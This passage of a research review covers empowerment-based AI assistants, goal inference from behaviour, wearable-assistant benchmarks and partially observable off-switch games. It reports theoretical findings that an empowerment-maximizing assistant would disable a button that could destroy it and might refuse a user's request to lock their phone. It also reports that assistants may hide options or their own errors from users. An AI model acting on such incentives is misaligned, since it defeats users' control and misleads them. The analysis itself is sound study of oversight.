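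Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on what follows, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. They made each training example by having a language model estimate the probability of each next piece of an existing program, then ending the example before the product of those probabilities fell below a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

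On 554 programming problems with a simulated programmer, a small Llama model trained this way led to more than twice as many correct solutions as the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on a coding problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without telling them which was which. One was the trained model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

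| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that makes fewer, shorter suggestions. It doesn't establish that empowerment was the reason, since another way of reducing the suggestions might have pleased them as much. The reported results also don't show whether participants solved more problems. The threshold was only about 0.06, so the assistant's suggestions could continue well past what was obvious.

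This training rule also poses a problem for anyone who wants initiative to stay with the user. It is closer to imitation than to the corridor example, because it has the assistant do whatever the person would predictably have done. Ellis and colleagues expect that future agents could take such actions automatically, but predictable actions can matter a great deal. For example, a user who confirms 99 payments out of 100 is very predictable, but the confirmation step exists so that they can stop the other one.

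### Options nobody wants

People often want to give up options, and the hovering lander is a small example of the difficulty this creates. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has far fewer choices of vacation, and an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason. The user who reads the news in bed might ask the assistant to lock their phone at eleven, and an assistant that only maximized empowerment would have a reason to refuse.

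An assistant that maximizes empowerment might also provide options that are no use to anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a user has three moves and one of four possible goals. One interface lets the user reach any of the goals and allows 13 distinguishable courses of events, which gives log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits of empowerment. The other blocks all four goals but offers seven switches that do nothing useful. The user can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8³ possible sequences, or 9 bits, so the assistant picks this interface.

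Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, answer this by counting goals the person can attain instead of states they can reach. Their measure of a person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>*ζ*</sup>

where *C*<sub>*g*</sub> is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, reduced for delay, and *ζ* is a number above 1 that favors reliable success. The useless switches now count for nothing. The measure also allows for people who choose badly from long menus. Suppose someone is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option, and *ζ* is 2. With two options their power is 0.63 bits, with six it is 1.09, and with 20 it falls back to 0.65. Six is the best number, whereas the original measure would keep rising with every option added.

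The same approach gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a user makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it. The chance that they get what they meant, reduced by 1 percent for each step of delay, is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice.

These results are theoretical, and some of the incentives they reveal are unwelcome. Heitzig and Potham find that their assistant would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. A user who can't delete the assistant has lost the most important choice. The assistant also needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Heitzig and Potham suggest it could give more weight to goals the user probably has. That would help the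 family with the child, but the assistant would be inferring goals again, as in an assistance game.

Designers could instead use empowerment as a limit, so that the assistant may not reduce the user's options unless ordered to. It would lock the phone at eleven because the user had asked, but wouldn't cancel a gym membership on its own. Heitzig and Potham mention a constraint like this, though they warn that it may sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

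### Whose options

An assistant can also give its user more options by taking them from someone else. One that keeps reserving the best meeting room for a manager leaves the rest of the team with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 400 randomly generated layouts on a small grid, each with a simulated user, an assistant and a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions influenced later states less than they would have with an assistant that moved at random.

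| What the assistant could do | Aim: the user's empowerment | Aim: the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the empowerment assistant did much less harm. This favors empowerment, but Yang and colleagues suspect that the result depends on a detail of the calculation. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for their movements, while the goal-inferring assistant treated those movements as interference and froze the bystander.

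When the team had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where they had previously lost out, and saw no significant change in the others. The user reached significantly fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that protects the weaker party more strongly. In its simplest version, two people with powers *I*₁ and *I*₂ have a joint score of −log₂(2<sup>−*I*₁</sup> + 2<sup>−*I*₂</sup>). If the user has 4 bits and a colleague has 1, the score is 0.83. Raising the user to 10 bits increases the score only to 1.00, while moving one bit from the user to the colleague increases it to 1.42. An assistant that followed this formula would sometimes give the manager's meeting room to the team, which may be fair but is not what most people expect from a personal assistant.

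## Can an assistant tell what people want from what they see and do?

Almost every design so far depends on goal inference, which means working out what the user wants without being told. Better models would fix failures caused by poor software, but no model can infer a goal from behavior that doesn't indicate it.

### Why behavior doesn't settle the goal

People's actions depend on what they want, but also on what they believe and how well they plan, remember and resist temptation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows the difficulty by imagining the best possible case, in which the assistant has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the user would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant can predict the user perfectly, but the table doesn't mark which actions are mistakes.

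Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers even this version entirely unsolved. A more accurate model of the user doesn't help, because perfect accuracy only produces a perfect imitation. To do better than its user, an assistant needs a separate account of the user's mistakes. Treating mistakes as random noise is good enough for driving across town, but Christiano doubts that it would work for running a company.

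Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and weaknesses. Together these produce the person's policy *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

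At best, an observer can learn a person's policy *π*, which is what they would do in each situation. Any policy is compatible with any reward function *R*, because the person's planner, the process that turns goals into actions, could ignore *R* and always produce *π*. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any goal.

Suppose a user walks past a gym every evening on the way home and never goes in. Here are five explanations that fit:

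| Type of user | What they want | How they turn wants into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested | To stay out of the gym | Competently |
| Contrary | To go to the gym | By always doing the opposite of what they want |
| Automatic | Nothing | By following a routine, whatever the goal |
| Self-satisfied | To do whatever they are in fact doing | By taking the action that pays off at once |
| Tempted | To go to the gym and get fit | By planning well in the morning and giving in to tiredness in the evening |

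Some of these explanations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the sensible ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A programmer can turn the uninterested user into the contrary one just by adding a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

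The automatic and self-satisfied users are also hard to rule out. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so, and these two are barely longer than that program. The tempted user takes longer to describe, because the program has to specify how strong the tiredness is and when it overrides what the user wants. If this takes 100 extra bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, the tempted user starts out 2<sup>100</sup> times less probable than the automatic one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. They prove the other steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

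People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or from a preference for simple explanations. One of these "normative assumptions", as they call them, is that hardly anyone reliably does the opposite of what they want. An assistant can infer goals too, if its designers or its training supply such assumptions.

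A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of these assumptions, so it is unlikely to take the contrary user seriously. It still has to decide whether the user is uninterested or tempted, and human judgment is a less reliable guide to that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

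### Two people who walk past the gym

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation. The model multiplies the value of anything *d* steps in the future by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. Under this rule, people can make a plan and then abandon it when the time comes.

In the gym example, *k* is 1 and time is measured in hours. A workout at six in the evening takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit an hour later. That benefit is worth 10 to the tempted user and 4 to the uninterested user.

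| | Value of going, judged at 8 a.m. | Value of going, judged at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted user | −6/11 + 10/12 = +0.29 | −6 + 10/2 = −1 |
| Uninterested user | −6/11 + 4/12 = −0.21 | −6 + 4/2 = −4 |

Two users walk past a gym every evening on their way home. One dislikes the gym, while the other wants to go but gives in to the temptation to skip it. An assistant that records only the walk home gets the same data about both, whether it watches for a day or a year. If it treats repeated choices as preferences, it will become more and more confident that the second user dislikes the gym.

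Evans and colleagues showed that richer behavior can help reveal what people want. In one example, a simulated person sets off toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. The route makes sense if the person planned to eat at the café and gave in on the way. In another, the person chose donuts twice and the café once. A standard model's output was that the person preferred donuts, while the researchers' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, which is only slightly better than chance.

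The researchers also asked 120 people to explain such routes. Those who saw the walk that ended at the donut shop rated temptation as the best explanation, but they had already seen the same person go to the café twice. An observer has less evidence about the gym user, because the gym is on the way home and passing it reveals no plan.

### What would separate them

The tempted user wants to go at eight in the morning, so evidence from the morning is worth more than another evening's walk. Other useful evidence comes from what the user looks at, says, regrets and corrects:

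| Evidence that the user wants to go | Why it could mislead | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Packs sports clothes in the morning | They may be for something else | Camera |
| Slows down and looks at the gym door | A poster may have caught their eye | Eye tracker, or roughly the camera |
| Says "I should have gone" at dinner | People say this out of guilt or politeness | Microphone |
| Still regrets it a week later | The answer may depend on the wording | A question from the assistant |
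| Corrects a plan that leaves out the gym | They may mean only this week | The user's own correction |

An assistant that shares a user's senses can collect the first three kinds of evidence if its devices are on at the right time. It can get evidence of considered regret and corrections only if the user takes part. The user's gaze could also reveal why a choice went wrong, since people can't weigh an option they didn't notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) pursues this idea by modeling people's attention together with their behavior.

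A few remarks can be stronger evidence of what a user wants than months of seeing the user walk past a place. Suppose a tempted user says "I should have gone" on 30 percent of evenings and an uninterested one says it on 5 percent. If an assistant hears the remark on three evenings out of ten, the odds that the user is tempted rise about 25-fold. This calculation assumes the evenings are independent, so it overstates the evidence if the remark is just a habit of speech.

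The theorem also applies to speech, however, because what users say is part of their behavior, and a planner could just as well produce false regret. The remark counts as evidence only if the assistant assumes that regret usually expresses a real wish and that the wish at breakfast should count for more than the one at the door. Most people would probably accept both assumptions for the gym, but no recording can confirm them.

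Even an assistant with access to people's thoughts would still have to infer some of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step in her brain stood for.

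Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related limit for people who misjudge their own experiences. Suppose an exercise class leaves a user feeling better 80 percent of the time, but the user notices only half of these successes. The user will choose exactly as an accurate user would if the class worked 40 percent of the time. No method that uses only their choices can be guaranteed to tell the two users apart better than random guessing. Shared senses could help, because an assistant may be able to observe some of the results, such as better sleep after the class.

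Biechy and colleagues prove that an active test can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased person keeps choosing it. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on beliefs. Few users would want an assistant to spoil their workouts to study them, so asking them is more practical.

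### Guessing the errand of the moment

Assistants mostly help with smaller matters than fitness, and the measurements there are more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can guess what a person wearing camera glasses wants right now. Their benchmark, WAGIBench, comes from Meta and has 3,477 recordings by 348 participants, about 30 seconds each and 29 hours in all.

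The participants acted out 165 scripts. In one, they put an object in the recycling bin and then turn to another item, and the goal is to look up whether that second item can be recycled. About two thirds of the goals were searches. Others included setting a timer, sending a message or adding something to a shopping list. Because each script specified the goal, the researchers had a correct answer to score against, which everyday footage rarely provides.

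Each recording came with four kinds of context:

- video from the glasses;
- sound, which the models received as a transcript;
- digital context, meaning the contents of seven apps such as a calendar and messages, which a language model invented to protect privacy;
- history, meaning written descriptions of up to five earlier recordings by the same participant, with their goals.

In the multiple-choice version, the model chose from four goals. Eleven people answered 584 of these questions, all of which needed only video and sound. When the wrong options resembled the right one, the people scored 93 percent and the best model 84 percent. When the options were clearly different, the people scored 97 percent and the best model 91 percent.

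In the open version, the model had to write the goal itself. A second language model graded the answer as very relevant (1), borderline (0.5) or irrelevant (0). These are results on the full dataset:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open version, average grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 87.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 77.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 71.5% | 0.25 |

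The best model's average grade was 0.55, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe as producing relevant goals 55 percent of the time. A model could also earn that grade with 40 percent very relevant answers and 30 percent borderline ones. The automatic grader agreed with human raters in 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75 percent). The study has no human score for the open version, so it is unclear how much models could still improve.

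When a task depended on another kind of context, adding it to the video raised scores by up to 35 percent on multiple choice and 30 percent in the open version. Sound helped most. For example, when one participant wondered aloud how to file taxes, a model that had only the video suggested a relaxing playlist. Apps and history helped less, apparently because most of their contents were irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant entries raised scores by up to a further 12 percent for apps and 5.6 percent for history. Larger models were better at ignoring these entries, though they sometimes failed. In one recording, the calendar contained a university application deadline, but the model suggested ways to decorate the Christmas tree in the background. This is a bad sign for long-term help, because a user's lasting plans are more likely to appear in a calendar or past behavior than in 30 seconds of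 video.

Some of the tasks were ambiguous too. In one clip, a person draws a vase. The scripted goal was to find pictures of vases and flowers, but all three human raters chose drawing tutorials, which seems an equally sensible guess.

The models tested on WAGIBench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The test's design is a more lasting limitation, because every goal was an immediate errand that the participants knew and acted out. The test includes no cases where people have mixed feelings about a goal, such as going to the gym.

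Even an assistant as good as the human raters would often do better to ask. With the earlier payoffs from the off-switch game, an assistant that is right 93 percent of the time gets 2.51 by acting and 2.64 by waiting for the decision of a user who errs 5 percent of the time. The inconvenience of being asked could cancel this small gain.

### Knowing when to speak

WAGIBench assumes that the user starts every interaction, so the models never had to decide whether to speak. Several projects in 2026 tested that decision.

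The EgoProactive challenge, part of a workshop at the computer vision conference ECCV, tested a simple version of this problem. The user said at the start what they were trying to do, and every eight seconds the assistant either interrupted or stayed silent. In the 700 released videos, interrupting was correct at 54.3 percent of 1,947 decision points. The challenge scored entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for interrupting and for staying silent.

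*Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes the winner among the larger models, which scored 0.718. On part of the released videos, a model that never spoke scored 0.31 and one that always interrupted scored 0.35. An early version of the winner had to decide whether to speak and compose its remark at the same time, and it spoke at only 146 of the 1,058 points where it should have. Umapathi then had the model answer only yes or no on whether to speak, which raised its score on those videos from 0.45 to 0.70. About 28 percent of its interruptions still came when it should have been silent.

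Model size made little difference. The winning model had 4.5 billion parameters and beat entries with 27 billion and 28.9 billion. The challenge didn't score what the assistant said, and the user had already stated the goal, so the score of 0.718 measures timing, not goal inference.

Scores are much lower when the assistant also has to work out what matters. Liao, Kokowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProactEgoMem*, tested 13 models on remembering things for the wearer without a request. The tasks were to save information such as a label or sign, to keep track of things like a running faucet, and to note where objects end up. The everyday part of the benchmark has 300 clips, averaging just over three minutes. These three results show the trade-off in notifying the wearer:

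| Model and task | Share of events it caught | Share of its messages that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, saving information | 79.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tracking what is on or open | 26.6% | 14.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, saving information | 9.0% | 29.6% |

The model that caught the most events sent about 50 wrong messages for each right one. The best F1 score for notifications was 19.0 percent. In a harder version of the task, the assistant had to start a recording or tracking tool, keep it running and stop it at the right time. No model caught more than 37.9 percent of those events. Of the starts that matched an event, 67 to 93 percent were late, depending on the type of model. One model opened 111 one-second trackers in a clip with seven events.

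The models had more trouble detecting events than understanding them. When they did detect an event in the harder version, they described it correctly 88 percent of the time on average. Liao and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the strongest current systems may do better.

A November study, *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026), casts doubt on what some of these tests measure. It examined two cooking benchmarks in which a model checks every five seconds whether a step is finished and whether the cook has made a mistake. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the video, reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step and marks the step finished at 30 seconds. On one benchmark, this timer got an F1 score of 0.373 for mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published model. The timer would be useless in practice because it confirmed no step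 at the right time. Chen therefore compared models with the best combinations of mistake and step-completion scores that blind rules could reach. Every published result on that benchmark fell within the blind rules' range, as did the results of all 12 untrained models that Chen ran on the other benchmark.

False alarms were a large part of the problem. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B raised them during 56 percent of correctly performed steps, and the much larger Qwen3.8-Max during 53 percent. Frequent checks make a false alarm likely even when the error rate per check is low. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a one-minute step with 12 checks has a 46 percent chance of at least one.

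To fix this, Chen trained the small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came equally long after a step began, but the step was finished in only one of them, so the model couldn't tell them apart by elapsed time. After this training, false alarms spoiled about 26 percent of correct steps. On new pairs of this kind, where elapsed time alone gives 50 percent accuracy, the model identified the finished step 90 to 92 percent of the time.

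It was worse at catching mistakes, detecting only 18 percent of them on the benchmark it hadn't trained on. Chen also checked 25 successful detections by hand and found that 13 named a different mistake from the one the cook had made, so an assistant can get credit for speaking at the right time even when it misidentifies the mistake.

### From an errand to a long-term goal

*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing long-term help. Its benchmark, EgoServe, has about 3,400 occasions for help in 128 hours of video. The help ranges from warnings about a knife to coaching on habits, which requires evidence from several days. A model gets credit only if it offers the right kind of help at about the right time.

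GPT-5-mini had an overall F1 score of 4.7 percent. The team's own system, which stores summaries, images and a network of related facts, scored 8.0 percent. Memory clearly helped with some long-term tasks, such as suggesting improvements to routines, where the score rose from 0 to 11.8 percent. But on habit coaching, the task most like the gym, the system with memory scored 3.7 percent, lower than GPT-5-mini's 5.7 percent.

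A perfect score on the benchmark would be hard to interpret. Google's Gemini drafted the correct answers from descriptions of the footage, and people then checked them. In one example, the system noticed that the wearer kept making long recordings with a phone and suggested ways to streamline this. The answer key shows that the suggestion was plausible, but not whether the wearer wanted it. Writing the answer key for habit coaching requires inferring what the wearer wants, which is the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

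An errand usually ends within minutes, and the user can tell at once whether the assistant guessed it correctly. Long-term goals are harder to infer because they may rarely show up in behavior, and the user may be failing at them, hiding them or still forming them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring goals from imperfect behavior assume that the person's way of acting stays fixed. That assumption doesn't hold for someone who joins a gym to find out whether they like it, since their behavior may change as they learn.

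A proper test would need answers from the users themselves. An assistant could observe volunteers for several months and make sealed predictions about what each one wants and which habits they would like to change. It shouldn't act on these predictions during the test, because its help might make them come true. The volunteers would state their goals at the start and again months later, with the questions in a different order. If their answers changed, the researchers would have to find out whether the goals had changed or had never been settled. The assistant should also be able to predict that a volunteer has no settled goal.

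The test would also need a simple baseline, like Chen's timer. Most people would like to exercise more and spend less time on their phones, so an assistant could score well by guessing those goals without observing anyone. The test should therefore compare the assistant with a model that knows only the volunteer's age and occupation, and with one that has interviewed the volunteer for ten minutes. If Gwern is right that ordinary days reveal little, the interview might reveal more than months of video. The same test could include the comparison of sources that Talebirad and colleagues propose.

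The hardest part of the test would use pairs of people who want different things but behave alike, such as two users who both walk past the gym. Someone who guesses from the shared behavior will be right about half the time, so any higher score has to come from other evidence. Researchers would need about 200 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 60 percent accuracy from guessing. Collecting the data would also take time, since EgoServe's longest recordings cover five days.

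## How shared observation changes the assistant's reasons to defer

In the original off-switch game, the assistant waits for permission because the user knows what an action is worth and the assistant doesn't. An assistant that sees and hears the same things as its user may need the user's answer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture". For a personal assistant, that architecture includes its camera and screen capture.

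The original game also leaves out anything the assistant knows that the user doesn't. An assistant may have read a whole rental contract while its user skimmed the first page. If the assistant waits for the user's decision, the user may refuse a good action or allow a bad one for lack of information.

### A game in which both sides are missing something

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the user and the assistant private information. The state of the world is random, and each of them observes part of it. As in the original game, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the user's decision. Both then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

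In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained code for the job. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

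| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the average payoff is −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is +2, so the user agrees. Over the four combinations, the pair earns an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code earns +3 or −1. With modern code, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, which earns 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other plan does as well. A user on version 1.0 refuses because the code might be modern, and only the assistant can tell whether it is. So even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its perfectly rational user may have a reason to act without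 permission.

### When one side's observations are redundant

It is simpler to work out whether the assistant should defer when one side knows everything useful that the other knows. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the user has already observed. In symbols, the assistant's observation *O*<sup>A</sup> is independent of the state *S* given the user's observation *O*<sup>H</sup>. The user's observations are redundant if the same holds with the roles reversed.

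"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that if the assistant's observations are redundant given the user's, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the user's observations are redundant given the assistant's, there is a best pair in which the assistant never defers. The better-informed side can make the decision because the other side could never correct a mistake. This holds even if neither side knows the whole state. In the original off-switch game, the assistant's observations are redundant, which is why it can always defer.

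An assistant has less reason to defer to its user when, as well as seeing what the user sees, it learns things that only the user used to know. A camera in the user's glasses doesn't by itself weaken the reason to defer. If the assistant knew only what the user had also seen and understood, its observations would be redundant, and it could leave every decision to the user.

### Watching the user or informing the user

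Garber and colleagues' table has enough information to calculate how sharing would change the file deletion example, though they don't do so themselves. If the assistant can read the version number on the user's screen, it knows everything that matters, so it runs the code in the two combinations that work and drops it in the other two. The pair earns an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant never asks a question.

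If the assistant instead can't see the screen but tells the user which code it has, the user knows everything that matters and approves the code in the same two combinations. The pair again earns 2.

| What they share | Average payoff | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the assistant always waits | 1 | The user |
| Nothing, and they follow the best plan | 1.75 | The assistant for legacy code, the user for modern |
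| The assistant learns the version | 2 | The assistant |
| The user learns the type of code | 2 | The user |
| Both learn both | 2 | Either |

This is a special case of a result by Garber and colleagues, who prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the listener can make all the decisions without lowering the payoff. A designer who considers only the payoff therefore has no reason to prefer an assistant that watches its user over one that explains itself, or the reverse, even though the user decides everything with the assistant that explains itself and nothing with the one that watches. Even a tiny penalty for each question would favor the assistant that watches, and even a slight wish by the user to be consulted would favor the one that explains.

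When the user and the assistant both know everything, they can leave the decision to the user without making the outcome worse. So shared observation removes one reason for the assistant to defer, but it doesn't create a reason not to. A designer who wants the user in charge has to specify that separately.

### Shared senses are not shared knowledge

In the game, the user's observations include the user's own goals. These observations become redundant only if the assistant also knows those goals, and a camera cannot record goals directly.

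Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the user has just remembered needing one of the files, in which case successful deletion is worth −10. The assistant sees both the version and the code, but doesn't know about the file. If it runs the code whenever it would work, the pair earns (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10)/4 = 0.6. If it asks in those two cases, the user stops the deletions they would regret, and the pair earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is 1 point more even though the assistant already had a full view of the screen.

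That advantage shrinks as the assistant gets better at inferring goals. If the chance that the user needs the file is 1 in 100, acting yields 1.93 and asking yields 1.98. How much an observant assistant should ask therefore depends heavily on how well it can infer the user's goals, which it does much better for errands than for long-term goals.

The assistant will usually have private information too. It can search the web while the user is talking, and it may have a record of a label the user saw a year ago and forgot. It can also process every frame from the camera, while the user notices only some of what is in view. So even when both receive the same images, they know different things.

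In the bookshop, the user and the assistant both see the cover, but each knows something the other doesn't. The user knows that the book is meant as a present for a friend, and the assistant has noticed that the friend's wish list no longer includes it. If the assistant acts alone, it may buy the book for the wrong reason. If it waits silently, it lets the user buy something the friend already has. It would do better to mention the wish list and leave the choice to the user.

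### When better information means fewer questions

It would be natural to expect a smooth path between the two extremes, with the assistant asking more as the user learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this is wrong. In a variant of their example, there are three versions and two types of code, all equally likely to occur together:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
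| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version. Running the code on 1.0 or 1.1 loses 0.75 on average, so the user refuses to run it on those versions and agrees on 2.0. The assistant does best by always waiting for the user's decision, and the pair earns 1.

Then the user learns to read the full version number. They now agree on version 1.1 as well, because code B works there. This makes their answer less useful with code A, because they now allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1 that they used to prevent, and they still refuse on version 1.0, where code A would have gained 1. The assistant therefore does best by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. The pair's payoff rises to 4/3, but the user has less say than before.

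Giving the assistant less information can also backfire. In another example, it offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but can annoy experts:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Only the user knows whether they are a novice or an expert. An assistant that can count the bugs asks the user when there are few or some and acts without asking when there are many, for a payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the payoff falls to 10/6. When it acts on the combined group, an expert loses 1 in one case and gains 2 in the other, so asking is no longer worthwhile. The less informed assistant therefore asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds. A user who blocks a source of information in order to be consulted more often could end up being consulted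 less.

A narrow channel for messages, such as a short notification, can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that may find itself in any of three situations. If it can't send messages, it does best by always waiting. If it has three possible messages, it can tell the user everything and still always wait. If it has only two, acting unasked in one of the situations, which may make up nearly all cases, is as good as always waiting under the payoffs they chose, and better if one of those payoffs is slightly higher.

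These examples show what is possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases occur in practice. They prove that better information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, as long as each side takes the other's policy into account. Real users, however, may not think about why an assistant is asking. In one example, a user who ignores the assistant's reason for asking gets a payoff of 1/2 with a rough view of the situation and only 1/3 with a more detailed one. An assistant that could choose between the two would have a reason to keep the view rough.

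### Hiding things for the user's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this temptation in a broader model. In their partially observable assistance game, the user and the assistant may each see only part of the state. The game can run for many steps, and each side's actions can change what the other observes. An action counts as observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but left the user better informed. The shortlist of five apartments fits this definition if the assistant could just as easily have shown all 40.

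Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant has no private information, there is always a best pair of policies in which it doesn't interfere. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, which works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If error logging is off, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own errors, whereas training on people's ratings can reward a system for hiding them.

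Most personal assistants do have private information, and then the result no longer holds. Suppose the user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, only some of which work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can only remove versions from the list. If five are available and two of them work, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, the user always succeeds, even without knowing that the list is incomplete. Emmons and colleagues prove that every best pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to hide something.

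One remedy is to let the assistant tell the user everything it has observed. At least one best pair of policies for the user and the assistant then again involves no interference. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to be a practical concern, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

Another simulation modeled a choice among five products. Each product has one quality that only the user can see and another that only the assistant might be able to see. Both are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the product's value is their sum. The user tends to pick the product that looks best to them, and the assistant can hide products before the user chooses. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average result. As the assistant knew more, the best number of products to hide rose, but only up to a point, because hiding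 a product also wasted what the user knew about it.

The simulation didn't include an assistant that simply told the user what it knew. For a user who makes no errors and an assistant that knows its quality for all five products, one can calculate the averages exactly:

| What the assistant does | Average value of the chosen product |
|---|---|
| Shows all five and says nothing | 1.33 |
| Hides the two that look worst to it | 1.42 |
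| Hides all but the one that looks best to it | 1.33 |
| Shows all five and tells the user its quality for each | 1.48 |

Hiding two products is better than saying nothing, but explaining openly is better still. Suppose the user is choosing an apartment and judges the light and the noise, while the assistant checks reviews of the landlords. Hiding the apartments with the two worst landlords helps, but it may also remove the one apartment whose light would have made up for its landlord.

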